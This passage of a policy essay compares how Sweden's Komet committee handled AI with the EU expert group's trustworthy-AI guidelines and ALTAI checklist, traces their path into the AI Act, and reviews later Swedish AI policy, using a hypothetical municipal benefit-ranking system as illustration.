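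After almost four years on the committee, Jermsten thought this work still needed to be done. In the anthology, he gave the example of a drone that can detect forest fires but can also film people in ways that violate their privacy. He wrote that "we need to develop processes" to support the necessary trade-offs between such benefits and risks.

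## How Komet handled AI, compared with the EU's ethics guidance

Komet treated artificial intelligence as one new technology among several and seems never to have issued principles for it. An EU group of 52 experts, appointed in 2018, wrote ethics guidelines for AI alone and then a long checklist to go with them. Much of their thinking later went into a binding law.

### AI as one item on a list

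In his article on responsible innovation, Simonsson mentioned AI only in a list of technologies and raised no ethical problem specific to it. None of the thirteen chapters in Komet's 2022 anthology has AI in its title. Simonsson's chapter gives examples of useful technology such as mobile phones, the payment app Swish, fossil-free steel and the devices that help his daughter with her diabetes.

Komet may well have written about AI at greater length in one of its many short papers, but no such paper has been found. It is also unclear how much its final report contains on the subject.

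There is a fair case for Komet's general approach, which avoided the need to define AI. Larsson (2020), in *AI i EU*, pointed out that AI has no agreed definition and that people tend to stop calling a technology AI once it becomes ordinary. Anyone who writes ethics guidance for AI alone first has to decide which technologies count.

But Larsson also showed that a general approach is likely to miss the prejudices AI can learn from people. Machine learning, the kind of AI that grew fastest in the 2010s, finds patterns in examples, often of what people have done before. Larsson mentioned a system that automatically recommended better-paid jobs to men, and another that American courts used to predict reoffending, with racist results. Drones don't learn prejudices from their owners, so a question that also works for drones will rarely reveal this problem.

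The government had also given the work on AI in public administration to agencies other than Komet. According to Larsson and Ledendal's *AI i offentlig sektor* (2022), in June 2021 it told four agencies to promote the use of AI in the public sector: Digg (the agency for digital government), the employment service, the companies registration office and the tax agency. They were to write a guide to AI for public bodies, in line with international guidelines. Digg had estimated that AI could free up 140 billion kronor a year, not counting the cost of introducing it. The agencies' final report, Digg's *Uppdrag att främja offentlig förvaltnings förmåga att använda AI* (2023), is dated 20 January 2023, three weeks after Komet closed. Komet's 2018 directive had excluded the digitalisation of the public sector, so this is not surprising. Still, it left the state's AI guide to agencies whose stated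 aim was welfare and competitiveness, rather than to Komet, which had ethics in its name.

### No known comment on the AI Act

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, and a month later the Swedish government sent it out for comment. The list of recipients, Infrastrukturdepartementet's *Europeiska kommissionens förslag till förordning om harmoniserade regler för artificiell intelligens* (2021), has about 130 names, including Amnesty's Swedish branch, Volvo and the municipality of Haparanda, but not Komet. Anyone may respond to a Swedish consultation uninvited, but no response from Komet has turned up. It is unclear whether Komet commented on the Commission's February 2020 white paper on AI.

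Komet did answer consultations on other subjects, as in its *Rapport 2022:14 Förslag som leder till transportsektorns klimatomställning* (2022). The ministry may also have asked Komet's staff for their views informally, since they worked for the government.

If Komet really was silent, it missed a good opportunity, because the proposal was full of what Komet called goal conflicts. The innovation agency Vinnova, Komet's partner in the morning conversations, replied in *Europeiska kommissionens förslag till förordning om harmoniserade regler för artificiell intelligens* (2021) that the intention was reasonable but that flaws and ambiguities would very probably do disproportionate harm to the EU's competitiveness. AI Sweden (2021), the national centre for applied AI, also saw a great risk to competitiveness, and to solutions that could improve welfare. The ministry had asked civil rights groups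 for their views too. Somebody needed to set out what each side would have to give up, which Simonsson had described as part of Komet's job.

### The EU ethics guidelines and ALTAI

The European Commission chose its expert group through an open call. The group included researchers in robotics, computer science and philosophy, companies such as Google, Bosch and Zalando, and consumer and digital rights organisations. Its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, both technically and socially. The experts left lawfulness to existing law, though Larsson observed that they still addressed legal matters, with data protection and who is responsible when something goes wrong.

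They started from the fundamental rights in EU law and derived four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. The last means that people should be able to find out what a system is for and, as far as possible, why it reached a particular result. Principles this general don't help an engineer much, so the experts turned them into seven requirements, all equally important, for the whole life of a system:

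- **Human agency and oversight:** people can make their own informed choices and step in when necessary.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** the system copes with errors and attacks, and fails without doing much damage.
- **Privacy and data governance:** personal data are safe, and somebody checks that the data are good enough.
- **Transparency:** decisions are traceable, and people know when they are dealing with AI.
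- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** the system works for different kinds of people and doesn't repeat old biases.
- **Societal and environmental well-being:** this covers effects on work, democracy and energy use, for example.
- **Accountability:** auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can get redress.

After a trial period, the group published ALTAI, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, in July 2020. It turns the seven requirements into questions for a team to answer about its own system. Some are mainly for developers, such as whether they tested the training data for bias and keep logs. Others, such as whether staff might rely on the system too much, matter more to deployers, the organisations that use it. The group recommended starting with an assessment of fundamental rights and including procurement officers and front-line staff on the team, along with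 programmers and lawyers.

Many of ALTAI's questions begin with "Did you", which makes them as easy to tick off as any checklist. Before ALTAI existed, Larsson had criticised AI ethics guidelines as generally strong on norms and weak on process. ALTAI partly addressed this by giving people questions to work through, but it was still voluntary.

### Where the approaches differ

| | Komet | EU expert group |
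|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any new technology | AI only |
| Addressee | Organisations that develop or introduce technology, and public officials | Developers and deployers of AI |
| Source of values | Environmental, social and economic sustainability | Fundamental rights |
| Specificity | Broad questions and models | Seven requirements with detailed questions |
| Procedure | Discussion, a list of actions, small trials | Assessment throughout the system's life |
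| Force | Voluntary | Voluntary, but later a basis for law |

The source of values probably matters most. Sustainability is a goal that a society can partly reach, so an official can accept a little less of it in one place for more in another. A right belongs to a particular person and limits what others may do to her for the sake of their goals. Someone whom a system has treated badly can say that it violated her right to equal treatment, but she would find it much harder to complain that it wasn't sustainable enough.

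Komet and the EU's expert group both cared about innovation and people. The expert group also wrote 33 recommendations on policy and investment, which were meant to lead to growth and competitiveness as well as inclusion, and the aims in Komet's directive included the safe and inclusive use of technology.

Like Komet, the EU guidelines discuss goal conflicts. One example is predictive policing, which might reduce crime but requires surveillance that restricts people's freedom. The experts wanted organisations to give reasons for such trade-offs and document them. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the organisation shouldn't go ahead with the system in that form, and they thought some rights, such as human dignity, could not be traded off at all. Komet's idea of a goal conflict, at least as Simonsson explained it, included no such limits.

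### An illustration: ranking benefit applications

A hypothetical Swedish municipality gets 600 applications for income support a month, and everyone waits about two weeks for a decision. The municipality buys software that ranks the applications by urgency so caseworkers can open the most urgent ones first. The supplier trained it on ten years of the municipality's files. People at the top of the list now wait three days, and people at the bottom wait five weeks.

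If the municipality used Komet's approach, it might set a baseline that a caseworker still makes every decision. The long-term risk is that politicians see the ranking as a reason not to hire more staff. Discussing different perspectives should bring out the goal conflict between quickly helping a family about to lose its home and keeping waiting times equal for everyone. The officials might then try the software in one district for six months. If they took the story of the stonecutters seriously, they would also want to know why applications take so long. They might find that the form confuses people and that a better one would shorten the queue without AI.

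But nothing in this would prompt them to check the training data. Suppose caseworkers used to handle complete applications fastest. Software trained on those cases would learn to treat complete forms as urgent, and people who leave boxes blank because their Swedish is poor would end up at the bottom of the queue. A trial that measured average waiting times could still look like a success.

ALTAI's questions about whom the data represent and whether the system treats some groups worse would probably uncover this. Its questions on oversight would also help the municipality check whether caseworkers ever open files near the bottom or have started to assume that those can wait, and whether an applicant can find out that software put her last and complain about it. The municipality can't answer most of these questions without the supplier, so it would have to demand access to the necessary information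 before signing the contract.

ALTAI is less likely to lead anyone to the better form, because it starts from a system someone has already decided to build or buy. It is also general. Larsson and Ledendal observed that the expert group worked mostly at a high level, while the problems differ greatly between emergency triage, municipal income support and face recognition in a school.

The municipality could satisfy all seven requirements and still leave some people without money for five weeks. The acceptable wait depends on how many caseworkers the local politicians want to pay for, and neither approach helps with that decision beyond getting people to discuss it.

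### Did industry soften the guidelines?

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the expert group, criticised the guidelines as soon as they were published. According to Larsson, Metzinger accused industry representatives and their allies of toning down drafts on banning certain uses of AI, including autonomous weapons and anything like China's social credit system. The published guidelines discuss such uses as concerns but don't rule them out.

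Others had similar worries. Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, feared that companies had too much influence over how societies would regulate AI. Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the expert group, warned that ethics could become a fig leaf that helps make technology acceptable and profitable but changes little about it. Thilo Hagendorff, an ethics researcher, went further, arguing that ethics has no means of enforcement, that companies like it for this reason, and that their voluntary commitments work against binding law.

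Larsson partly agreed. He had no doubt that many companies display self-regulation to avoid stricter rules from outside, but he suggested that the speed of the field may have mattered just as much. Critical research on AI was young, and soft guidelines could be a way of managing until researchers had given lawmakers a solid basis for legislation.

Events have mostly supported Larsson. Ursula von der Leyen, as a candidate for president of the European Commission, promised legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first hundred days. The Commission published only a white paper in that time, in February 2020, and proposed the law fourteen months later. Larsson and Ledendal found clear traces of the expert group's work in the white paper. The white paper outlined the idea of stricter rules for riskier uses, and the proposed law included a modified version of it.

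Metzinger may still have been right that lobbyists weakened the text, even though it later turned out to be useful. The EU's AI Act now bans one of his two examples, social scoring. It doesn't cover the other, autonomous weapons, because it excludes AI for military purposes.

The charge hardly applies to Komet, because Komet doesn't seem to have had any prohibitions for industry to soften. Jermsten wrote in the Komet anthology that we should neither ban everything we don't know about nor uncritically embrace everything new. Simonsson did mention that some kinds of stem cell research were held back in the early 2000s, but the researchers had imposed that restraint on themselves. Most of Komet's members came from public authorities, the courts and similar bodies, not from technology companies. Lobbyists would have had little to add, since the government had already put competitiveness first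 in the directive.

Hagendorff's point about enforcement applies to Komet's self-assessment tool. But his claim that voluntary ethics gets in the way of law fits Komet badly, because proposing new rules was a large part of its task.

### From voluntary guidance to the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The following year, the European Commission (2025) proposed amendments to it, saying the act had created a single market for "trustworthy and human-centred" AI. Both adjectives were already central to the 2019 guidelines.

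The act would make a considerable difference to the invented municipality, because it classifies AI that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. The supplier of such a system has to check the training data for bias and document how the system works, and a public body that uses it must assess the effect on fundamental rights. These requirements closely resemble ALTAI's questions, but under the act an authority can demand the answers.

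The supplier might object that its software isn't high-risk because it only sorts the queue and doesn't judge eligibility. Voluntary guidance doesn't have this problem, because people who can ignore a questionnaire have no need to argue that it doesn't apply to them.

The Commission's November 2025 proposal, part of a drive to reduce the burden of regulation, would postpone the duties for this kind of high-risk system until December 2027 at the latest. Larsson (2023) expressed the old worry behind it in the subtitle of *Reglering av AI*, which translates roughly as "too little too late or too much too early?" Simonsson's spinning jenny and red flag were examples of these two mistakes.

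### Swedish AI policy after Komet

Sweden also needed national rules to go with the act. The inquiry on these rules, SOU 2025:101, proposed a supplementary law, an ordinance and a division of duties between authorities, according to the reply from Funktionsrätt Sverige (2026), an umbrella organisation for 54 disability associations. The finance ministry asked 146 bodies for comments by 23 February 2026 (Finansdepartementet, *Remissinstanser för SOU 2025:101 Anpassningar till AI-förordningen*). There is no sign that the inquiry built on Komet's work, and it had little reason to, because its task was to work out how to apply an EU law.

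The closest thing to a successor to Komet was the AI Commission, which the government appointed in December 2023 to strengthen the development and use of AI in a sustainable and safe way. The commission delivered its roadmap seven months early. The official version, SOU 2025:12 (AI-kommissionen, 2025), contains 75 proposals and reports that Sweden fell from 15th to 25th place in an international AI index between 2020 and 2024 and came 57th of 83 countries on political governance.

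One of the commission's experts was Jon Simonsson, a senior ministry official who is almost certainly the person who chaired Komet, since the name and title match. Some of the commission's complaints also resemble his. It blamed the Swedish administrative model for encouraging authorities to work in silos, and thought that many organisations avoided AI for fear of doing something wrong. But such complaints about Swedish administration are common, and neither the commission's summary nor its account of the problem mentions Komet.

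Komet's favourite adjective, "responsible", has stayed in use more than its documents have. AI Sweden now helps its partner organisations with "responsible AI", meaning making it possible to adopt AI while protecting democratic values and quality of life. It divides the subject into regulation and compliance, ethics and sustainability, and security and reliability. Like Komet, it wants to promote a technology and keep it responsible. Compliance is the newer part, since organisations now have an AI law to comply with. AI Sweden doesn't credit Komet in its description of the three areas, and "responsible" is too common a word for its use to be evidence of Komet's influence.

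Ethics has a small place in the AI Commission's plan. The commission listed what a working Swedish AI "ecosystem" needs, from electricity and computing power to venture capital and leadership, but did not include ethics. It discussed ethics mainly as something that affects whether the public will accept AI, along with privacy and security. Simonsson had given much the same reason, public acceptance, for caring about people who lose out from innovation.

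The commission did see that people who can't use digital services may find it harder to get help from the state as more of the welfare system relies on AI. Its main remedy was public education, which will help those who can learn to use the new services but won't do much for people like the father in Bornemark and Gold's essay.
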